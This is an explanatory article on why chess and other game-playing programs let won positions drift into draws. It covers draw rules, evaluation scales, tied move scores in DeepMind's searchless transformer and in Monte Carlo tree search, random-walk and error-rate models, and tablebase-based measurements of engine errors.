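# Why game-playing programs let won games become draws, and how they are made to finish

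## Won positions, draw rules and how programs choose moves

A program that plays chess, Go or a similar board game can reach a position where it could force a win and still fail to win. Bad moves explain many of these failures, but not all. David Eppstein gave a small chess example in lecture notes for *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a UC Irvine course on programming board games. White has a queen, and a king on d6. Black's king is on e8, and White can give checkmate at once by moving the queen to e7. All but one of White's other moves also win, but more slowly. Suppose White moves the king to e6 instead. Black can reply with the king to d8 or f8, and White can mate next move against either. But suppose Black goes to d8, White moves the king back to d6, and Black returns to e8. White kept the win throughout and could have given mate on either turn, but the position is now the same as at the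 start.

A position is won when one side can force a win against any defence. Whether a position is won does not depend on who is playing it. Turning a won position into an actual win is called conversion, and this does depend on the player. Shuffling means making moves that keep the win but bring it no closer, like the king's trip to e6 and back.

### How a won game becomes a draw

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves the opponent without a legal move. The international federation's Laws of Chess, in force from January 2023 (FIDE, 2022), also contain several rules that end a game without a winner. A win earns one point and a draw half a point, so a player who carelessly lets one of these rules end a won game loses half a point.

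Stalemate is a draw in which the player to move has no legal move and the king is not in check. A queen can easily stalemate a lone king. If the black king is in the corner on a8 and the white king is on b6, moving the white queen to b7 gives checkmate. Moving it to c7 instead gives stalemate, because the queen covers every square the black king could move to but does not attack the king. The game is also drawn if the black king captures the queen, since neither side can give mate with only a king.

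Under FIDE's threefold repetition rule, a player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred, or is about to occur, for the third time. The same side must be to move each time, with the same moves available to both players, but the occurrences need not be consecutive. In the king-and-queen example, the starting position is the first occurrence, and the king's trip out and back produces the second. If White repeats the trip, it will have passed up mate in one four times, and Black can write down the move king to e8, declare it to the arbiter and claim the draw.

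Shuffling less regularly avoids the repetition but runs into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. King moves don't reset the count. The draw is automatic once a position has occurred five times, or after seventy-five such moves by each player unless the last of them is checkmate. A player who runs out of time normally loses, but the game is drawn if the opponent has no possible way to give mate, so a player with a queen against a bare king who runs out of time only draws.

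A program that delays a win can even lose if its opponent has useful moves to make. At the 1971 ACM computer chess championship, the program Coko III announced a forced mate and followed the line until it could mate with queen to b2. Instead, it moved its king between c1 and c2 for seven turns, according to the moves in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Coko* article. Meanwhile Genie, the program playing Black, advanced a pawn from f6 to h1, promoted it to a queen and went on to win. No position repeated, because Black kept moving pawns. The article attributes Coko's play to an apparent bug that made other moves score higher than mate in one. This fault is cruder than the one in Eppstein's example, but the resulting play looks much the same.

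Computer experiments often add their own limit on game length. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. During training, they stopped any chess or shogi game that exceeded a maximum length and recorded a draw. They also stopped Go games that ran too long, but scored the board as it stood, so the player who was ahead still won. Some games cannot go on indefinitely. In Othello, every move adds a piece to the board, so the game must finish within 64 moves, according to the UC Irvine notes.

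### Evaluations and policies

In the game of Nim, a simple formula determines who is winning. Nobody has such a formula for chess, so Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed estimating who is winning with a function f(P) that assigns a number to any position P. Programs still work this way, and the number is called the position's evaluation. It is traditionally measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so an evaluation of 300 once meant an advantage of about three pawns.

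Scores have since become less closely tied to material. Stockfish is a leading open-source chess engine, and its developers now set the scale so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while zero means an almost certain draw. They refit the scale as the engine changes. A September 2026 refit, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), changed the displayed scores but not the engine's play.

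A win percentage, from 0 to 100%, states the result that a program expects for the side to move. The chess site Lichess computes it from centipawns with a curve based on real games, which simplifies to

win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position scores 50%, an advantage of 300 centipawns about 75%, one of 1,000 about 97.5% and one of 1,300 about 99.2%. A mistake that loses 300 centipawns therefore lowers the percentage by 25 points for a player who was 300 ahead, but by less than 2 points for a player who was 1,300 ahead. Lichess treats such a loss in an already won game as largely irrelevant, which is reasonable for grading human play. The scale is less useful to a program that has to finish the game, because good and poor winning moves get similar percentages. A position at 99% is very probably won, but the percentage is an estimate rather than a proof.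 Lichess's version is based on games between players rated around 2300, and Stockfish's on games the engine played against itself.

A policy is the rule that maps a position to a choice of move. The simplest kind evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation. Another kind is a neural network that produces the choice directly. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. How well a policy can handle the draw rules depends on its input. AlphaZero's input includes the recent positions, a count of repetitions and a count of moves without progress, so the network at least has the information it would need to avoid a draw.

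### Looking ahead

A program searches by examining what could follow each move before choosing one. In minimax search, it assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself, so White picks the highest evaluation and Black the lowest. Suppose White can play A or B. Black's two replies to A lead to evaluations of +3 and −1, and its two replies to B lead to +1 and +0.5. Black would choose the lower evaluation in each case, so A is worth −1 to White and B is worth +0.5. White therefore plays B, even though one reply to A leads to +3.

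The program then repeats the calculation one ply (one move by one player) deeper. A mate in 5, meaning checkmate that White can force in five moves, requires nine plies. That is close to the practical limit for searching every line, which Stockfish's developers put at eight or perhaps ten plies even for a program that evaluates millions of positions a second. To search deeper, engines skip some branches. Alpha-beta pruning skips only branches that provably cannot affect the choice of move, while other rules discard or shorten lines that merely look unpromising. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered roughly 1.5 moves per ply. An engine that searches this selectively can miss a short mate that plain minimax would have found.

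The program gives each move a score and plays the move with the highest one. According to the UC Irvine notes, an alpha-beta search easily falls into the king shuffle if every winning position has the same score. Programmers usually prevent this by scoring a win slightly lower for each ply it takes.

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those with good results so far but still trying less explored ones. When the search reaches a position with untried moves, it adds a new position to the tree, plays the game out from there with random or partly random moves, and passes the result back to every position along the path. In the standard version described in *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023), a position's value is the average result of all simulated games that passed through it.

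AlphaZero replaces the random games with its network's estimate of the result, and uses the network's move probabilities to guide the search towards likely moves. In match play it chose the move that the search had visited most often. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large branch, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the top. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of the games in a 100-game match.

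When few enough pieces remain, a program can look up the exact result in an endgame tablebase instead of estimating it. Tablebases, which AlphaZero did not use, cover every position with up to six pieces, and in some cases seven. Programmers build them backwards from all the checkmates. They mark the positions from which the winner can move into a checkmate, then the positions in which every defence leads to a marked position, and continue until there is nothing left to mark. A tablebase may also store the distance to mate, which is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner plays the fastest win and the loser the longest defence. In the king-and-queen example, this distance is one ply whenever White is to move. If White shuffles, it is still one ply on White's next turn, and only the queen move brings it to zero.

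### Three ways to fail

One reason a program may play a long game from the stronger side without ever winning is that it has no method of winning. *A Program to Play Chess End Games* (Huberman, 1968) describes a program for three endings that relied on explicit definitions of "better" and "worse" positions. Each ending had its own set of definitions, translated from chess books. Using them, Huberman could prove that the program reaches checkmate from any starting position. Without them, and with mate too deep for the search to find, the program would move its pieces aimlessly because it would have no way to compare how close positions are to mate.

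In the king-and-queen example, by contrast, the shortest possible search finds the mate. White has several ways to win but doesn't complete any of them.

A blunder, by contrast, is a single move that changes the outcome, turning a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Queen to c7 in the stalemate example is a blunder because it immediately turns a win into a draw.

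A tablebase and the program's own evaluations will usually distinguish these cases, but the final score will not. If the tablebase shows a win throughout but the evaluations never rose to match, the program probably had no method for winning. If the evaluations were high and every move kept the win, but the distance to mate failed to shrink, the program was shuffling. If the tablebase result changes after a move, that move was the blunder. Repetition is harder to identify because tablebase results don't depend on earlier moves. The tablebase lists each of White's king moves as winning, including the one that lets Black claim the draw.

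Even a program that rarely errs can blunder if it keeps shuffling in a won position, because fifty extra moves are fifty more chances to give stalemate or leave the queen where the king can take it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a DeepMind chess network that plays without search. When several moves share the top score, the program chooses among them somewhat at random, so the game drags on and small chances of a mistake add up until a nearly certain win ends as a draw or even a loss.

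## Why many winning moves get the same score

The UC Irvine notes warned in 1999 that a search can go round in circles when all wins score the same. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper on DeepMind's chess network, describes the same problem in a program that learns its scores and calls it "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory". The program gives many winning moves nearly the same score because it treats all forced mates as equal and because the formula that turns centipawns into win percentages levels off once a player is far ahead.

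### From Stockfish's scores to the network's moves

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. They extracted about 530 million different positions and had Stockfish 16 examine each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced about 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 23 years.

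They then turned each score into a win percentage with the Lichess formula and sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. The bin is the label, the answer the network should learn to give for that position and move.

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Ruoss and colleagues trained three sizes, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The input is a string of 77 characters that describes the position, followed by one symbol for the move being evaluated. The output is a probability for each of the 128 bins.

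To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, computes each move's expected win percentage, and plays the move with the highest. If the network gives a move a 90% chance of belonging in the last bin, whose midpoint is 99.61%, and a 10% chance of belonging in the bin below, whose midpoint is 98.83%, the move's expected win percentage is 0.9 × 99.61 + 0.1 × 98.83, or about 99.53%.

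This works well in most positions. The largest network chose Stockfish's best move in 69.4% of test positions and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. But the program doesn't look ahead, so it can only favour a faster win if the network has learned to score faster wins higher. The network is unlikely to learn this because its labels barely differ between faster and slower wins.

### Every forced mate counts as 100%

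When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all these results to a win percentage of 100%, which discarded the number of moves. A mate in 1 and a mate in 20 therefore have the same label.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks on two other targets, and neither restores the missing information. One network predicts the value of a position rather than of a move. The program then picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent, but the opponent's win percentage is 0% whether they face mate in 1 or mate in 20.

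The other network has the same problem, even though it predicts Stockfish's best move directly instead of comparing scores. Ruoss and colleagues defined the best move as the one with the highest win percentage. If three moves force mate, all three have 100%, and the definition does not favor the shortest mate.

### Large leads get nearly equal percentages

Stockfish often reports a huge advantage without having found a mate. In these positions, many winning moves get the same score because the curve of the Lichess formula flattens as the lead grows.

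The last of the 128 bins begins at 100 × 127/128, or 99.22%. To find the matching lead, solve the formula for centipawns:

centipawns = ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316

Every lead of more than about 13 pawns therefore falls into the last bin. A lead of 14 pawns has a win percentage of 99.43%, and a lead of 40 pawns has 99.99996%. In the first version of the paper, the label records only the bin, so these two positions get the same label. A player who is 14 pawns ahead could win a queen and a rook without changing the label. A later version spreads each label around the exact percentage, which leaves a small difference between 14 and 40 pawns but still none between one mate and another.

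The bins are much finer in balanced positions. Just above 50%, a bin covers about 8 centipawns. The second-to-last bin covers about 190 centipawns, from 1,125 to 1,316, and the last bin has no upper limit. So the network has to learn small differences when the game is close, but none when one side is winning easily.

The lead at which the curve flattens depends on whose games it describes. The Lichess curve, which describes human games, gives a three-pawn lead a winning chance of only about 75%. Engines waste such leads far less often. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) estimates that a Stockfish evaluation of +3 means a winning chance of more than 99%. If Ruoss and colleagues had used a curve based on engine games, the ties would have begun at much smaller leads.

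A very high evaluation can also be wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a computer tournament game in which Stockfish evaluated a position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation then stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. The opponent, Leela Chess Zero, had built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. Monroe and Chalmers's own network gave the position a 76% chance of a draw. So when a program makes no progress despite a very high evaluation, it may be failing to finish a won game, or there may be no win to find.

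### Would more bins help?

Ruoss and colleagues tested five different bin counts, using their smallest type of network and training data from 1 million games. For each count, the table shows their results and the lead at which the last bin begins, computed from the Lichess formula.

| Number of bins | Last bin begins at | Equivalent lead | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
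| 16 | 93.75% | 7.4 pawns | 83.0% | 61.4% |
| 32 | 96.88% | 9.3 pawns | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| 64 | 98.44% | 11.3 pawns | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| 128 | 99.22% | 13.2 pawns | 83.8% | 63.4% |
| 256 | 99.61% | 15.0 pawns | 83.7% | 63.0% |

The table shows almost no gain beyond 32 or 64 bins, although Ruoss and colleagues conclude that more bins improve performance. It also gives little evidence about how well the program finishes won games. Each puzzle has one clearly best line of play, so the puzzles rarely test a choice between many winning moves, and neither measure counts how often the program lets a win become a draw.

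More bins would separate some of the large leads. Each doubling of the number of bins raises the start of the last bin by about 1.9 pawns. With 256 bins, leads of 14 and 40 pawns fall into different bins, but leads of 16 and 40 pawns still fall into the same one. The program would need about 2.5 million bins for the last one to begin at 40 pawns.

Adding more bins doesn't separate the mates, because they all have a win percentage of exactly 100% and belong in the last bin however narrow it is. Removing the bins doesn't help either. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to output the win percentage as a single number, but it still learned the same 100% for every mate. It solved slightly more puzzles than the version with bins (82.6% against 81.3%) but chose Stockfish's best move less often (58.9% against 62.3%).

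*Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a forum post about the paper, gives the example of a king and rook against a lone king, where the program may switch between winning lines without ever giving mate. The post attributes this to the bins. They contribute when Stockfish reports only a large lead, but once Stockfish has found the mates, the moves are already tied before the program sorts anything into bins.

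### How the program chooses between equal moves

Ruoss and colleagues show a position from a game between their 9-million-parameter network, playing White, and a human with a Lichess blitz rating of 2145. A knight check on h6 would have forced mate in 3, but the network chose a knight check on d6, which forced mate in 5. Other moves also won.

Both knight moves had the same correct label, the last bin, but the network's predictions are never perfect, and a tiny error is enough to decide between the moves. Suppose the network gave the move to d6 a 98% chance of belonging in the last bin and the move to h6 a 97% chance, with the remainder in the bin below. The expected values would be 99.594% and 99.586%. The program would move the knight to d6 because of a difference of 0.008 percentage points, which is unrelated to how soon White wins.

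The slower move is harmless if White then follows the mate in 5 to its end. After Black's reply, White can force mate in 4. But the program scores every legal move afresh, with no record of the plan behind its last move. If another move forces mate in 6, it has the same label as the move that continues the mate in 4, so a small scoring error can lead the program to play it. White would then be further from mate than before, although its win percentage would still be close to 100%.

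Ruoss and colleagues say that the program can end up playing "somewhat randomly" in such positions. Its choices look random because the prediction errors vary from one position to the next in ways unrelated to the length of the win. The program always plays the move with the highest expected value, so the same input leads to the same choice.

The scores may vary even when the same position comes up again. The program's 77-character input includes the current move number and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. When the pieces return to their earlier squares, at least one of these numbers has changed, and a different move may now have the highest score. A program that shuffles may therefore leave or return to a repeated position by luck.

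Even outside won positions, the network is much more reliable at picking the best move than at ranking all the moves. Ruoss and colleagues compared its ranking of all legal moves with Stockfish's, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The largest network scored 0.300.

When Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength, the program chose only its first five moves at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be picked. This varied the games and stopped opponents from winning the same game repeatedly. Assuming win percentages are written as fractions between 0 and 1, the setting they used makes a move that is one percentage point better about seven times as likely. Moves that differ by 0.008 percentage points would be almost equally likely.

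Ruoss and colleagues also say that sampling a bad move could spoil a won game. With their reported settings, this could happen only in the first five moves, when few games are already won, so later mistakes must come from the network's predictions. The researchers added two safeguards, a check for repetitions and a call to Stockfish when several moves have very high scores, but neither changes what the network has learned.

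### Ties in Monte Carlo tree search

A program that looks ahead has more information, but it can still end up with equal scores. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe its search. At each position s in the tree, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

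Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average result found so far after the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the move's prior, the probability the network gave it before the search. N is the number of times the search has visited the move. The parameter c controls how much the search explores. It starts at 1.745 by default and grows slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore favors moves that have produced good results, or that have a high prior and few visits so far. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

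In a won position, most sensible moves lead to evaluations near +1, and a checkmate counts as +1 whether it comes after 3 moves or 30. These moves therefore have almost the same Q values, so the priors largely determine how the search divides its visits among them.

Suppose a position has two winning moves: A, which wins quickly but has a prior of 0.2, and B, which wins slowly and has a prior of 0.8. If both have the same Q, the search keeps P / (1 + N) roughly equal for the two moves, so it divides its visits roughly in proportion to their priors. After 400 visits, A has about 80 and B about 320. The program therefore plays B, which the network already favored before the search began.

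Suppose instead that A's results are slightly better, with an average of 0.99 against 0.98 for B. With c held at 1.745, A now gets about 87 of the 400 visits. After 10,000 visits it has about 3,260, which is still less than half as many as B. A overtakes B only after about 44,000 visits. Because c grows during the search, it would really take even longer. AlphaZero could examine 44,000 positions in about half a second on its own hardware, but many programs search far less. The version of AlphaZero that Ruoss and colleagues compared with their network ran 400 simulations per move.

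The example shows what happens when a program relies only on average results. It leaves out any special treatment of proved mates and Leela's optional term for favouring shorter wins. A longer search helps if the faster win has even a slightly higher average, but if the averages are equal, it keeps dividing its visits according to the priors.

### How strongly the prior affects the choice

Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search Leela needs to overcome a poor prior. They examined the moves that Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had found the solution but the final layer gave another move a higher probability. They then let the full engine search these puzzles and recorded how often it played the correct first move.

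When the engine searches only one position, it plays the move with the highest prior, so it solved none of them. It solved 53.7% with a limit of 8 positions, 78.3% with 32, 92.0% with 128, 97.8% with 800 and 99.1% with 2,048. When the researchers took the priors from the second-to-last layer instead, the engine solved 75.3% with a limit of 8 positions. The better priors greatly reduced the searching needed, but a longer search corrected nearly all the errors without them.

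These puzzles are favourable to search because their solutions are clearly better than the alternatives. In 97.0% of them, Leela's own estimate of the result, Q, was higher after the correct move than after the move its network chose, so the search could use that difference to favour the correct move. When two moves both win easily, their Q values may be almost equal.

The priors may even favour the slower win. In the same set of puzzles, 76.9% of the correct moves gave check, but in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and less to attacking the opponent's. When they changed the network's internal activity to reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles without search.

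Such caution usually makes sense in chess. The results show that a network can initially favour safe, quiet moves, which often prolong a won game. They don't show how often Leela passes over a quick mate for a slower win, because the researchers deliberately chose puzzles in which the network failed.

### A short search that still drew a won game

Minimax search has the same problem if its scores don't depend on the length of the win. A deeper search may confirm that several moves win, but the program still has no reason to choose the fastest.

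*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in SOLIS, a chess program developed at Baylor University. SOLIS uses a transformer to turn each position into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Training brings positions with similar win percentages close together and moves the others apart. The 5 million training positions came from the dataset that Ruoss and colleagues built with Stockfish.

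The researchers then averaged the embeddings of positions White was certain to win, and separately those of positions Black was certain to win. Their "advantage vector" points from the second average to the first. SOLIS scores a position by how far its embedding lies in this direction. It then runs a minimax search of up to five plies, keeping only the few best-scoring moves from each position, usually three.

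SOLIS plays well while searching few positions. When it keeps three moves at each step, a five-ply search examines at most 364 positions. In 200 games against Stockfish limited to the same depth, the larger version of SOLIS scored 107.5 points to Stockfish's 92.5. In separate games against strength-limited versions of Stockfish, it reached an estimated rating above 2500 with a five-ply search.

But its training brings many winning positions together. Hamara and colleagues counted two positions as similar if their win percentages differed by less than 5 points. A position with a forced mate has a win percentage of 100%, so it counts as similar to every position above 95%. By the Lichess formula, those are positions with a lead of more than about 8 pawns. The training therefore pulls quick mates, slow mates and large material leads towards the same region of the space. Any remaining differences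 between their scores need not reflect how close the player is to mate.

In Hamara and colleagues' Game I, SOLIS played White against Stockfish, and both programs searched three plies. By move 50, Black had only a king and two pawns. White had a rook, a knight and three pawns, including one on c7 that could move to c8 and become a queen, which Black could not capture.

White could have promoted the pawn on every turn from move 50 to move 87, but never did. It gave away its knight on move 53 and lost another pawn on move 57. It spent most of the remaining moves shifting its rook along the c-file and its king around the first two ranks while Black's king went back and forth. After White's 87th move, the same position had occurred four times, and the game was a draw.

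One game can't show how often SOLIS fails in this way, but a shallow search was not the cause here. The new queen would have appeared after one ply, and the program searched three. It already had many ways to win, and its scores did not lead it to choose the one that would have made progress.

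## How delay costs the win

Each extra move that a shuffling program plays is another chance to blunder. Suppose that the program has the same chance e of such an outcome-changing error on each move. It keeps the win for one move with probability 1 − e, for two moves with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and in general

probability that the win survives n moves = (1 − e)^n

If each move has a 0.1% chance of throwing away the win, the win survives 5 moves 99.5% of the time, 100 moves 90.5% of the time, 300 moves 74% of the time and about 693 moves half of the time.

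### Errors do not come at a constant rate

The formula assumes that every move carries the same risk and that errors on different moves are independent. Neither is quite true.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) measured how much the risk varies for human players. The study took positions with at most six pieces from an amateur chess server and from international tournaments, and used a tablebase to find the errors that changed the outcome. It compared how often players made such an error with the share of legal moves that were errors. The results fitted a simple model well, in which tournament players are about 100 times as likely to choose a given safe move as a given error, and amateurs in three-minute games about 15 times as likely. Under this model, a tournament player errs about 0.1% of the time when a tenth of the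 legal moves are errors, and about 8% of the time when nine tenths are. Extra moves therefore put a win at much greater risk when only one or two moves preserve it than when almost any move does.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose a program plays nine out of ten won endings perfectly but has a 1% chance of error per move in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but after 300 moves it has kept the win in about 90% of games rather than 74%, because nearly all the failures come from one kind of ending. In the extreme case, a program that always plays the same move in the same position can repeat a cycle of safe moves any number of times without risking an error, and the only danger is that the draw rules will end the game.

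How much delay lowers the chance of winning also depends on the opponent. The formula treats the win as gone after the program's first error, but a weak opponent may then make a mistake that restores it, and many people resign long before the program makes an error. Ruoss and colleagues reported a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 for their largest network against people, but only 2299 against other programs. One explanation they suggest is that people tend to resign when the network is clearly winning, while programs play on. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. They did not test which explanation is right.

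### A random walk towards mate

A random walk is a simple model of a program that ignores the distance to mate. Suppose the program can force mate in 10 moves, and each move it makes is equally likely to bring mate one move closer or put it one move further away. Mate is never more than 20 moves away, so from 20 the program always goes to 19.

Let L(k) be the average number of moves the program needs when mate is k moves away. Then L(0) = 0, and

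L(k) = 1 + ½ L(k − 1) + ½ L(k + 1), for k from 1 to 19

L(20) = 1 + L(19)

The solution is L(k) = k × (40 − k). As a check, the average of L(k − 1) and L(k + 1) is k × (40 − k) − 1, which is one move less than L(k). At the upper end, L(20) is 400 and L(19) is 399, as required. From 10 moves away, the program needs 10 × 30 = 300 moves on average instead of 10.

With an error chance of 0.1% per move, direct play keeps the win 99% of the time. For the walk, it's tempting to put 300 moves into the survival formula and get 74%, but the walks vary in length. About half of them finish within 190 moves, and the short ones save more wins than the long ones lose. Let W(k) be the chance of reaching mate without an error from k moves away. Then W(0) = 1, and

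W(k) = 0.999 × ½ × (W(k − 1) + W(k + 1)), for k from 1 to 19

W(20) = 0.999 × W(19)

The solution uses the hyperbolic cosine, cosh x = (exp(x) + exp(−x)) / 2:

W(k) = cosh((20 − k) × t) / cosh(20 × t), where cosh t = 1/0.999, so t ≈ 0.0447

From 10 moves away this is 1.102 / 1.428, or about 77%.

The fifty-move rule does much more damage. If no capture or pawn move resets the count, the program has to reach mate within fifty moves. One way to do so is to finish the fifty moves with a net gain of at least 10, which takes at least 30 moves in the right direction. If the program tossed a coin for each move, it would manage this 10.1% of the time. But it may also reach mate earlier, on a walk that would have drifted back if the game had gone on. Reversing every step after the moment of mate pairs each of these walks with one that ends with a net gain of more than 10, and 5.9% of walks do that.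 The total is about 16%. (The ceiling at 20 hardly matters, because few walks can go up to 20 and back to zero within fifty moves.)

So this program would lose 23% of its wins to errors alone, and 84% to the fifty-move rule alone. Even a slight tendency to move towards mate helps a great deal. If 55% of the moves go towards mate, the average length falls from 300 moves to 94, and if 60% do, it falls to 50.

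These figures are illustrative. In a real ending, one careless move can put mate several moves further off, the defender can make mistakes, and some distances from mate are much harder to get past than others.

### Players that never give up the win

Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) studies a more realistic version of the walk, in which imaginary players of different strengths choose moves at random but favour those that leave a shorter win. Haworth and Andrist later ran games with these players in *Model Endgame Analysis*. The probability that a player chooses a move that leaves a win d moves away is proportional to (d + 1)^−c, where c measures the player's skill. A player with c = 0 is equally likely to choose any move it may play. With c = 20, the player is 6.7 times as likely to choose a move that leaves 19 moves to go as one that leaves 21. Its preference is much stronger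 close to the end, where it is more than 800 times as likely to choose a move that leaves 4 moves to go as one that leaves 6.

Haworth and Andrist gave the player with c = 20 a queen against a rook, and prevented it from choosing any move that gave up the win. The defender played perfectly. They used two starting positions from which perfect play takes 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate, and suspended the repetition and fifty-move rules. Across 2,000 games, the player needed 95.6 moves on average, with a range of 37 to 395. From its move probabilities, they calculated that it had a 12.67% chance of finishing within fifty moves. Under the normal rules, it would therefore fail to win about seven games in eight, even though it never makes a move that gives up the win.

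The grandmaster Walter Browne ran into the same limit in the late 1970s, when he played two exhibition games against Ken Thompson's chess program Belle. Browne had a queen against Belle's rook, and Belle defended using a table of perfect moves. Both games started 31 moves from capturing the rook or giving mate, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win within the fifty-move limit. According to Haworth, he had wasted 27 by move 42 of the first game, and Belle claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule. In the second game he wasted exactly 19 and won on move 50.

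Programs without such a table have done much worse. Haworth and Andrist also analysed a 2002 game in which the chess program Fritz played itself and reached a won ending with two bishops against a knight. Over 49 moves, the attacking side's inaccuracies lengthened the win by 210 moves, and the defending side's inaccuracies shortened it by 169. The attacker was only 8 moves closer to winning than at the start, and the game was a draw.

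### Measured error rates

Endgame tablebases can be used to measure a real program's chance of error. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero as it stood in 2021, with a strong network from May of that year and a weak one from very early in training. They used nine endings with three or four pieces, and tested every legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million in all. Each network chose a move on its own and then with a Monte Carlo tree search of 400 simulations.

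Search greatly reduced errors. In endings with a pawn on each side, for example, the strong network made 20,884 errors in 4.7 million positions without search and 423 with it. With search, it made no errors in any of the three-piece endings.

In queen against rook, search corrected every error in positions where the result was only a few moves away, but some errors remained in positions where it was further off. A program that moves further from mate can therefore return to positions that its search doesn't handle reliably. In one position from the study, two king moves won and a third only drew. Leela chose the drawing move and needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning one.

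*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the networks of both engines, without search, on endings with three, four and five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Leela's network made an outcome-changing error in 1.32% of won positions and Stockfish's in 1.47%. Rates varied widely between endings. Stockfish's network erred in 0.26% of won positions with a queen and a rook against a pawn, and in 4.34% with a bishop and a knight against a pawn. In some of the harder endings, letting both engines search up to 400 positions per move sharply reduced the errors.

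The table shows the results of the survival formula using the overall rates. The rates from Haque and colleagues combine won and drawn positions, while those from Sadmine and colleagues cover only won positions.

| Program | Error rate | Win survives 10 moves | 100 moves | 300 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Leela network, no search (Haque and colleagues) | 10.0% | 35.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
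| Weak Leela network, 400 simulations (Haque and colleagues) | 0.83% | 92.0% | 43.4% | 8.2% |
| Strong Leela network, no search (Haque and colleagues) | 0.23% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Strong Leela network, 400 simulations (Haque and colleagues) | 0.0035% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Leela network, no search (Sadmine and colleagues) | 1.32% | 87.6% | 26.5% | 1.9% |
| Stockfish network, no search (Sadmine and colleagues) | 1.47% | 86.2% | 22.7% | 1.2% |

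The engines have changed since these rates were measured, and the two studies used different endings, networks and settings, so the higher rate in 2023 doesn't mean that Leela got worse. Both studies also weight every position equally, though a real game passes through only some of them. The table is most useful for comparing kinds of program. Even a good network runs a serious risk of an error if it plays without search and lets a won ending drag on for 100 moves, whereas the strong network with search could shuffle for 300 moves and rarely make one.

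A program could make no errors by either study's definition and still fail to win. Both studies count a move as correct if the position is still won, even if the move turns a mate in 3 into a mate in 20. Sadmine and colleagues also set the count for the fifty-move rule to zero in every position. Haque and colleagues left for future work how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from mate, and how often this would lead to a draw under the fifty-move rule.

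*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) measures both kinds of failure in a very different kind of program. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote every weight of several game-playing networks from the rules alone, without any training. One network plays king and queen against king. It chooses its moves without search, but it contains exact tests for mate in one and for stalemate.

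Garrido Merchán checked this network in all 144,508 legal positions with White to move. It gave mate whenever mate in one was available, and it never allowed an avoidable stalemate or lost the queen unnecessarily. Apart from the draw rules, those two mistakes are the only ways to spoil the win in this ending, so its error rate was zero. But its move brought mate closer in only 39.06% of the positions. In 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply, it gave mate in 9.13% and reached the move limit in the rest.

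The limit was 30 moves, three times the longest win, so some of these games might still have ended in mate before the fifty-move rule applied. A separate network for the same ending, written by the language model Grok 4.7, did about as well. It never stalemated its opponent or lost its queen in the test games, but it mated a perfect defender in only 10% of 200 games.

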